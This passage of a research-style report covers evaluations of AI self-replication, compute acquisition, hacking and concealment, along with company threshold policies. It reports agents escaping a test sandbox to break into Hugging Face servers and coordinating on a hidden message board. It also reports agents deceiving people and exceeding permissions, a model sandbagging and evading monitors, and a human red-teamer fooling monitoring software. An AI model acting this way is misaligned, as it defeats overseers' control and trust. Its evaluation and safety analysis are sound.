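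Scarcity, competition and customer checks offer little protection here, because the developer already has the hardware and has given its agents access to some of it. The main protection is that the developer can compare the jobs running on its chips with the jobs its staff have approved, and cut power to the chips running any job it cannot explain. Where a cloud partner owns the hardware, the developer can also check the partner's usage records, which an agent inside the developer's network may be unable to change.

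## How the ability to acquire compute is tested

Evaluators split the ability to get and keep machines into parts and test each one in a controlled setting. The most direct test would be to let an AI system try to get its own machines on the open internet, but that would be reckless because a success might be impossible to undo. Models failed nearly all of the controlled tests in early 2023 and passed more than half of them by the summer of 2025. There is much less evidence about whether a system could keep its machines while people were trying to take them back.

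### The parts of the ability

METR published the first detailed tests. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do four things without human help:

- earn money, whether by freelance work or by crime
- turn that money, or anything else it has, into extra computing power
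- set up its weights and supporting software on other machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and adopt another

A system can meet this definition without escaping from its developer. METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone leaked or stole a model's weights, since the model would then not need to copy them out itself. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models.

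The UK AI Security Institute does test whether models can obtain weights. Its RepliBench benchmark covers four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying a model onto that compute, and persisting there. The table gives example tests from both organisations.

| Part | Example of a test | Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money | Set up a Bitcoin wallet that can receive payments | Kinniment and colleagues | Earning anything to put in it |
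| Passing identity checks | Satisfy the customer checks needed to use financial services | AI Security Institute | Real providers, because the test is a simplified version |
| Renting machines | Buy computing power from a cloud provider | AI Security Institute | Paying the bill month after month |
| Running a model | Install a small open model on a cloud server | Kinniment and colleagues | Getting the account, which the testers supplied |
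| Staying in operation | Write a script that restarts the agent when its machine restarts | Kinniment and colleagues | People trying to remove it |

### METR's tests in 2023

METR built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. The hardest included retraining a small open model to handle longer texts and using a fake email to obtain a student's university password. The student had agreed to take part, and the testers intercepted the agent's messages.

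The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not recover when something went wrong. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student and based its message on that person's interests. It also refused to continue ten times. The testers replaced each refusal with a statement of agreement and let it continue, because they were testing whether it could do the task, not whether it would.

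METR had chosen tasks that it thought were easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that could replicate should therefore have solved most or all of them. Failure was good evidence that these agents could not replicate, but success would have been much weaker evidence that they could.

Kinniment and colleagues warned that the models' failures set no upper bound on how dangerous a model could be, because other people could train it further or build better software around it. They also did not think the tests gave much assurance about the next generation of models, unless developers ran more tests during training.

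### RepliBench and the institute's later figures

The AI Security Institute released RepliBench in April 2025, with 86 tasks grouped into 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strongest of the five models in the first round. On 15 of the 20 families, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When the institute counted only the hardest version of each family, the number fell to nine.

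According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a subset of 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The leading models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and compute, and had more difficulty copying a model onto the new machines and keeping access to them. The institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

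These figures describe models released by October 2025, and today's models are much stronger. The order in which the stages improved is probably more informative than the scores. If that order holds, the first sign of trouble in the real world would be systems that can rent a server but soon lose it.

### The claim that models had crossed a "red line"

In December 2024, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, could replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The researchers told each system to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then let it work without intervening. Llama produced a separate, working copy in 5 of 10 trials, and Qwen did so in 9 of 10.

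Some failures were quite basic. In three trials, Llama failed to identify what replication required. One kind of mistake was to leave out the language model that the copy needed to run, then keep waiting for the copy to reply. Another system shut down its own model while trying to fix a technical conflict, which ended the trial.

The main criticism of the "red line" claim is that the task was too easy. The researchers supplied the machine, which had eight powerful chips and room for two copies, and the model's files were already in the folder where the system started work. The system only had to copy some files and start the right programs, which is routine work for a software engineer. It did not have to earn money, open an account, pass an identity check or avoid being noticed.

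Despite this criticism, supplying the weights was fair, because both models are free to download and METR's definition doesn't require a system to steal its own weights. Pan and colleagues also had a good reason to avoid closed models. A copy of an agent that depends on OpenAI's servers stops working when OpenAI switches off the model, so only a system with its own weights can make an independent copy. But because the hardware was supplied too, the systems didn't have to obtain any, and that is the step that makes replication relevant to acquiring compute.

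Pan and colleagues added two more alarming scenarios. In one, a system copied itself just before a shutdown, and in the other, it made a copy and told the copy to do the same. In both cases, the researchers had arranged for the system to be told to replicate. The results are evidence that a person could set up a self-copying program with an open model, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would try to save itself.

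*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025) repeated the claim and argued that this kind of experiment tests the whole process from start to finish, whereas earlier evaluators had tested only separate subtasks. Testing the whole process is a real advantage because a system can be good at every step and still fail to connect them, but the Fudan test does so only by leaving out the hardest steps.

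### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

Two models with the same average score across the stages of replication can differ in how often they complete the whole process. Suppose replication has four stages, and a model must succeed at all four in a row. One model has a 60% chance at each stage. Another has a 95% chance at each of the first two stages, 30% at the third and 20% at the fourth. Both average 60%, but the first completes all four stages about 13% of the time and the second about 5% of the time.

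Repeated attempts greatly increase the chance of success. If failures had no consequences and attempts were independent, the first model would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the second about 43%. In practice, a failure might alert a cloud provider or the police, which would make the next attempt harder. A test that allows ten attempts therefore overstates the risk from a system unless it can fail unnoticed.

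A model could also pass every separate test and still fail to carry out the whole process. Testers usually start each test with the right account open and the right files in place, but a system working alone has to start each stage with whatever the previous one left behind, such as an account that the provider has begun to question or a server with too little memory. No test in the table involves anyone trying to stop the model, and most end within hours, while a replicating system would have to pay its bills and repair its faults for months.

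Failing one part is not much more conclusive, because a system may be able to find another way to do it. It might pay a person to pass an identity check, or a sympathiser could give it money it cannot earn. An agent already working inside an AI company could skip both steps.

Anyone who relies on a model's failure at one stage as evidence that it can't replicate would therefore need to show that every realistic route to replication includes that stage. The best candidate is the final stage, surviving attempts to shut the system down. People can help a system get its first server, but it still has to survive those attempts unless they keep supplying new servers.

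### Agents inside AI companies

In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the case of agents already inside an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used those models. As noted in the previous section, METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have protected a large one.

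METR based this conclusion on several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. Starting a hidden job on a company's chips is mostly a software task, but keeping it hidden depends on these weaker skills.

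METR also asked whether agents would attempt this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR's examples of exceeding permissions include acquiring or using resources the agent was not meant to have. An agent with no wish for power might therefore start a small unauthorised job just to get more computing time.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software had access only to the researcher's actions, and it would have detected the plan almost immediately if it had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

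This difference favours the defenders for now, because the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor could read that reasoning. METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. Monitoring would become less effective if models learned to plan without writing anything down, or to write reasoning that misled the monitor.

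METR's approach avoids some of the difficulty with separate tests. METR considered what agents could do, what they tended to do and what would stop them in the settings where they actually worked. However, the result is a judgement by one group of experts, with no score that another evaluator could reproduce.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Two months later, in July 2026, an accident provided real-world evidence. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI reported that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level control over part of its systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents were trying to solve their assigned test and had guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material.

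The incident shows that agents could gain control of machines no one had given them, and that this could go unnoticed for days. The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Earlier, on 27 June, staff had traced an alert to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it.

The incident is much weaker evidence about whether agents can keep compute. The agents were trying to get answers to a test and did not appear to be trying to keep the servers. The models behind them were running on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping the models. OpenAI reported shutting down all work involving that family of models by 23 July, though it found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

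Two details bear on persistence. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on a hidden message board. One agent, whose computing budget was running out, passed its work to a successor with a larger budget. This allowed the project to continue without the agent that began it, although both budgets came from OpenAI. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained high-level access to an OpenAI system by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping a group of agents may therefore not be enough unless someone also removes what they leave behind.

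Surviving would have been harder for the agents, because they would have needed to move the model's weights to machines outside OpenAI, run the model there and keep it running after both companies began looking for it. RepliBench suggests that models were weakest at those later stages in 2025. The incident does not show how much they have improved since.

### Replication thresholds in company policy

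The Fudan researchers wrote in their 2024 paper that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all placed self-replication at the highest level of their risk guidelines. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies made the ability less prominent in their policies, even as models improved at the tasks it involves.

Anthropic was the first of the three to change. Its original 2023 policy treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, it added its threshold for AI research and replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities in general. A model that reached the checkpoint would get further tests but would not automatically need stronger safeguards.

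Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included a capability level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped that level in February 2025. Its new levels for models that might undermine human control covered reasoning ability, such as whether a model could get around monitoring.

There is a reasonable case for relying on broader thresholds like these, but a threshold for AI research alone would not trigger any response to a model that is a mediocre researcher and can still rent the two machines it needs to run. The case for broader thresholds is that a model that can do the work of an AI company's engineers can surely set up a server, and that getting round monitoring is a large part of running a hidden copy.

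OpenAI made replication one of its research categories in April 2025. It was still developing threat models and better tests for these categories, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The change matters because replication has no High or Critical level that would require safeguards. If OpenAI found that a model could support itself on rented servers, its framework would require no particular response unless the model also reached a level in another category, such as cybersecurity. That exception might cover a system that breaks into machines, as the agents did at Hugging Face, but not one that pays for them.

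RepliBench appeared in the same month as OpenAI's change, so a lack of tests is a weaker reason for leaving replication out than it was in early 2025. Choosing a pass mark would still be difficult. An average score would be a poor choice, because two models with the same average can differ widely in their chance of completing the whole chain. A better basis for a threshold would be success at the final stage, where the system has to keep running while people try to shut it down. Developers could set alert thresholds on the earlier stages.

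## Rival candidates and the order in which thresholds are crossed

Persuasion, self-improvement and acquiring compute can each help an AI system gain the other two, though some of these effects are much weaker than others. Among the other abilities that might matter most, hacking has the strongest recent evidence, because in September 2026 it became the first ability that OpenAI rated at its highest level. Some writers doubt that any single threshold is decisive.

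### How the abilities supply one another

| From | To | How | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Compute | Someone pays for servers or hands over a password | A few helpers can rent a few machines, but not a data centre |
| Persuasion | Self-improvement | Staff approve a training run | Approval does not supply research skill |
| Compute | Persuasion | More conversations at once, and more drafts of each reply | People's attention is still limited |
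| Compute | Self-improvement | More AI researchers and more experiments | The system must already be good at research |
| Self-improvement | Persuasion | General gains tend to carry over | Data on lasting persuasion are slow to collect |
| Self-improvement | Compute | Better software does more with the same chips, and a better hacker can take more | Software cannot manufacture chips |

One weak link can stop the loop from sustaining itself. Suppose the loop runs from persuasion to compute to self-improvement and back, and a 10% improvement in each ability produces a 5% improvement in the next, a ratio of 0.5. An initial 10% gain in persuasion comes back as 1.25%, then as about 0.16%, and soon fades. The loop sustains itself only if the three ratios multiply to at least 1. If one of them is only 0.1, the other two must multiply to at least 10.

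Turning compute into self-improvement matters most in the scenario where an AI system escapes. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe AI agents that copy their own software onto the internet, acquire resources and keep improving, becoming extremely dangerous only after months or years. This would be slow with rented hardware. If training a successor took 10,000 chips three months, the roughly 500 chips that $1 million a month can rent would take five years.

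Clymer and colleagues point out that thieves who already own a large data centre could use stolen AI software to build stronger systems without recruiting talented researchers. Google similarly explains why a model that could fully automate AI research needs exceptional security. Such a model could quickly lead to abilities far beyond all of Google's other critical levels, but only for someone with enough computing power.

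Self-improvement is the best way for a system to gain the other abilities if it already has a great deal of hardware. Persuasion and acquiring compute are more useful for getting a system started than for making it more capable.

### Hacking and the rating of GPT-6 Astra

Hacking can supply passwords, money and machines without anyone's agreement, so it can partly replace both persuasion and renting compute. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity when it released the model on 3 September 2026, but Astra had not reached even the lower level, High, for self-improvement.

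Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

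The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and could use up to 64 subordinate agents. It took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

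Other results were less clear. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it recalled from the following year. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

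OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the expert-led tests OpenAI describes covered only a few. The rating is therefore partly a judgement about how well the model would do against other systems. That judgement was cautious but reasonable, since proof would have required letting the model attack many more critical systems.

Whether hacking alone could cause a catastrophe depends on the target. OpenAI's scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars. The first two could plausibly cause what OpenAI calls severe harm, but the third would fall well short, because the threshold for economic damage is hundreds of billions of dollars.

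Defenders can use the same abilities, which is the main argument against treating hacking as decisive. A model that finds a flaw can also help write the fix, and OpenAI had Astra do this after the expert-led tests. Google expects automated defence to limit the damage if someone steals a model that is good at hacking. But a fix protects only machines whose owners install it, and a hospital or power station may take months to do so.

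### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI's response to Astra is the clearest case so far of a capability threshold changing what a developer does. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

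According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing at the Critical level.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, rather than the threshold, clearly prompted some of OpenAI's measures. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Other measures clearly came from the threshold. After 7 August, OpenAI extended required monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools, and it required its strictest security for work involving Astra. The two-week pause could have come from either. OpenAI's post gives both reasons, and Fortune reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct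 reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

OpenAI introduced the new monitoring because it thought a model like this required it. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed for its first browser attack, but it may be too long to stop an attack on a poorly protected system.

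OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating. In practice, the top threshold delayed the release by some weeks and led to extra safeguards and limits on who could use the most advanced hacking functions, but it did not prevent the release.

### The order in OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's ratings provide the fullest public record of the order in which one company's models have reached its thresholds.

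| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Models approach High for biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 models are High for biology and cybersecurity, but below High for self-improvement |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra is the first model rated Critical for cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra is High for self-improvement |

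The July ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the November one from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The first model rated Critical for hacking was released only about 11 weeks before the first rated High for self-improvement. But a model can reach the first threshold without reaching the second. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra, is Critical for cybersecurity and below High for self-improvement.

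Ability in one field can also rise quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' success at hacking contests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model might reach its High level of cybersecurity capability, and within about three months it released one that did.

This order counts against a simple version of the gateway argument, in which self-improvement comes first and dangerous hacking follows from it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that automated research speeds up the other abilities, since AI was already helping with research before any model reached High. The order also depends on where OpenAI set its thresholds. GPT-6 Astra was at most nine bugs short of the provisional mark on the main debugging test, so a slightly lower mark might have put both crossings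 in the same week.

### Concealment and situational awareness

A hidden server, a slow campaign of persuasion and sabotaged research all work only while people fail to notice them. This makes concealment a possible bottleneck for misaligned AI. Google has had a threshold for it since February 2025, and in April 2026 made it one of the new "tracked" levels that sit below the critical ones. The level combines two abilities:

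- Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running.
- Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight.

A model reaches the level when its reasoning gives it enough of both that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Google requires a full safety case only at the critical levels. At this level, it periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if that risk is unacceptable.

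Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule, which was to assume misalignment and look only at capability. Applying that rule strictly here would be impractical, because awareness of its surroundings also makes a model more useful. But a model's propensities are hardest to judge when it can hide what it is doing.

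Some evidence suggests that these abilities are improving alongside hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, so the tests measured ability rather than inclination. In other tests, Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

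The UK AI Security Institute tested a related ability, solving competition mathematics problems without writing out the reasoning. According to OpenAI, the institute estimated Astra's time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems before. This matters because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on written reasoning.

However, concealment is dangerous only because it gives a system time to use its other abilities. It matters little when a person openly directs a model to do harm, because that person already knows what the model is doing and has reason to help hide it.

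### Help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are the main case in which the first danger comes from people misusing AI, and it does not require an AI system with goals of its own. A model that answers questions well could be enough, because the person supplies the intention, the laboratory and the manual work. Restricting what the model can use, such as the internet or a budget, therefore offers little protection when the danger is in its advice.

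A model reaches Google's critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI. Google warns that leaked model weights could be highly damaging here because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. Software companies can release a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer.

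OpenAI uses two levels, depending on who needs the help:

- At High, the model gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat.
- At Critical, it helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention.

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High. Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while OpenAI estimates that an expert at the 80th percentile would score about 31%. Astra also passed two of the other three tests for this level, but one of those passes depended on OpenAI counting refusals as correct answers. That raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, against a pass mark of 80%. The adjustment is sensible for a safety test, because a model that refuses may well know the answer, but it makes 90% an upper limit on Astra's ability. Astra did not score above the mark on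 any of the four tests for Critical, three of which are new.

The main objection is that making a weapon takes more than written answers. OpenAI thinks one of the biggest obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, including knowledge that people usually gain by doing the work. It also expects an attacker would need tailored help at many steps. Each request gives the company another chance to refuse, notice a pattern and close the account. This defence does not work if the attacker has downloaded the model's weights.

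Automation could also reduce the practical skill an attacker needs. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure using harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. An attacker who could send instructions to an automated laboratory would need much less skill, but would need access to such a laboratory, and its owners could check what customers ordered.

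Persuasion, self-improvement and acquiring compute add little to a model's ability to help with a biological attack. A model could provide that help even if it couldn't improve itself, keep itself running on a rented server or change anyone's mind. If a few people are more likely than a misaligned system to cause a catastrophe in the next few years, there is a strong case for ranking this threshold first.

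### Accounts without a decisive threshold

Redwood Research argues that the risk from misaligned AI rises with general capability, for three reasons. More capable models are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone detecting it, because they can do more reasoning that people cannot read. People also use them more and let them take more kinds of action, because this is profitable. Finally, they are better at causing harm or escaping control if they try. On this view, risk can rise sharply even if no single ability changes suddenly, because all three factors increase together.

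Redwood Research also gives rough estimates, for a company that makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment:

| Effect of AI on AI research | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Ten times as fast | 5% |
| Fully automated | 25% |

Between the first two rows, the speed of research rises about threefold and the risk twentyfold. These are one organisation's guesses, which it calls very uncertain, but they show how a steep rise can be mistaken for a threshold. The organisation also uses AI research as a measure of overall capability, which is a different reason to watch it from the belief that self-improvement would itself cause the disaster.

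*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes people losing influence gradually. Christiano suggested that people would use AI to pursue whatever is easiest to measure. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. As AI systems took over more decisions, the gap between the measure and the real aim would widen, and people would become less able to correct it. Christiano also described systems that had learned to seek influence because doing so worked well in training. They might behave well until a crisis caused many of them to fail at once.

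*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI system sought it. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and replaced the soldiers. Competition would make this shift hard to stop, since a company or country that kept people in charge might fall behind one that didn't.

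One objection is that a slow change would give voters time to respond by taxing AI companies, protecting certain jobs for people or requiring human approval for important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same process could weaken voters' ability to insist on such measures, for example if AI companies had far more money to spend on lobbying. Neither side can point to a close precedent, because earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work but left people essential to the economy as a whole.

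If these accounts are right, testing models one at a time would miss the danger, because the danger depends on how much of society's work and decision-making people hand over to AI. Models that look harmless could do the most damage, since people would trust them with more. A capability threshold might still mark when this handover becomes possible, such as the point at which AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people, but it would not show how much people had already handed over.

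### What people have proposed to act on

Proposals for a public response have focused more on self-improvement and human control than on persuasion. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines. They said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers or regulators about its ability to cross the other four lines. The list includes persuasion only as deception of the people responsible for the system.

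The line on self-improvement is hard to apply because, as Clymer and colleagues note, the criteria for meaningful human approval are unclear. A company could arguably comply with it by having a researcher click "approve" on a thousand AI-designed experiments a day, even if the researcher had no real control over them.

After a workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues suggested a more measurable threshold. By their definition, AI has automated most of a company's research and engineering when losing its AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff thought that AI made them about four times as productive. If they were right, losing AI would have cut their output by three-quarters, and the company had already crossed this threshold. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, but the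 true multiple would have to be about two or less to change this conclusion. However, Clymer and colleagues intended their thresholds as tools for communication, not as triggers for action.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Leaving the choice of lines to governments made it easier for people with different fears to sign, but postponed the disagreement about which abilities matter most.

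Later proposals focus more narrowly on AI that builds AI. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who opposes a general pause, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlined a law for leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and allow the government to block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting that model help build the next one.

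The wait targets the feedback loop in the self-improvement argument. A company could still release the model or sell its services, but it would have time to examine the model before it influenced its successor. It is doubtful that 90 days is long enough. METR's review of Anthropic's July 2026 models came out about 113 days after the assessment date. Outside evaluators would have to work faster or share their conclusions privately before publishing.

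David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The criticism has real merit. Anthropic already pays for much of the testing that the law would require, while a smaller competitor would have to build testing teams from nothing. A national law would also not bind developers abroad, who could use the 90 days to catch up. Limiting the law to the strongest models would ease the burden on small companies, but it would not help with foreign competition, which is one reason the employees' letter asked for an international effort.

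Other critics could reasonably object that the wait is too weak. Waiting does not by itself make a model safer, so much depends on what evaluators find and whether the government is willing to use its power to block training. The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". A company might avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly better models, each helping to build the next, unless the law measured the total improvement since the last wait.

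Accidents may influence lawmakers more than any of these thresholds, because they are easier to explain to the public than test scores. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company set up the model's internet access incorrectly. Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed security incidents, and US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But a law written in response to hacking incidents might do little about a model that helps a novice make a weapon, or one that quietly does most of a company's research.

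## Why a test can miss a threshold that has been crossed

A law or company policy tied to a capability threshold has no effect if nobody notices that a model has crossed it. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's AI research threshold, which shows how hard this can be to judge. Tests for persuasion and for acquiring compute can fail in many of the same ways.

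### Weak elicitation

GPT-6 Astra's first browser attack shows how much elicitation matters. Astra had 29 hours and a team of subordinate agents. If testers had run a single agent for one afternoon, they would probably have recorded a failure and might have concluded that Astra lacked the ability.

Outside testers can have very little time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them, according to OpenAI.

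The gap between a model's test results and its real abilities may also widen after testing, as users write better software around the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can test it again with the new tools and restrict it if necessary. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a test before release would have to allow for every tool that people will build while the model is in use. Developers can lower their alert thresholds to allow for this, but how far to lower them is largely a guess. They could make a better guess by retesting old models with the best current tools and measuring how much the scores have risen since release.

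Refusals can hide ability too, which is why OpenAI counts them as correct answers in its biology tests. But this adjustment can make a model that has only become more cautious look more capable. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that the few large gains in Astra's biology scores are probably artefacts of it. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 questions and answers two-thirds of the rest correctly. Its adjusted score is 70. A successor that knows as much but refuses 30 questions scores about 77. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a version they have not trained to refuse, but they then have to keep that version secure.

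### Tests that models have outgrown

Testers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A saturated test can't rule out a higher level of ability. Anthropic's tests for AI research were mostly saturated by February 2026, so the company fell back on a staff survey, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes.

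Tests of safeguards also saturate, and a near-perfect score can make a remaining weakness look negligible. OpenAI tested whether Astra would obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. Gray Swan, an outside company, ran a similar test with 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases. With the failure rate from OpenAI's test, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once in only about 3% of cases.

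Testers can respond with a harder test, but they often build it from tasks that existing models get wrong. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts that its attacker models had written to get round the refusals of earlier GPT models. Those earlier models were bound to do badly, so Astra's better score partly reflects a test aimed at their weaknesses. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. This makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to resist a familiar attacker, but the comparison with older models is still uneven.

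### Scores without a fixed unit

A point on a test need not represent the same amount of ability at the bottom of the range as at the top, which matters for alert thresholds. In the earlier example of a model gaining 5 points a month, the warning time was right only if the model gained the last 20 points before the dangerous level as quickly as the 20 before them.

Epoch AI's capability index combines many tests by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

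score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a set to 1, a model one unit below the test's difficulty scores 27%, a model at that difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The rise from 27% to 50% is thus one unit of capability, and the rise from 50% to 88% is two. These distances depend on the choice of curve. Other curves fit the data about as well and would rank the models in nearly the same order, but with different gaps.

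On CoBench, Anthropic's test of research ability, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. The remaining distance is about 2.8 times the gain from Mythos Preview to Model 2 if measured in points, and about 3.7 times that gain if measured on the S-shaped curve. If each gain of that size took three months, the threshold would be about 8 months away by the first measure and 11 by the second, and there is no way to tell from the scores which estimate is better.

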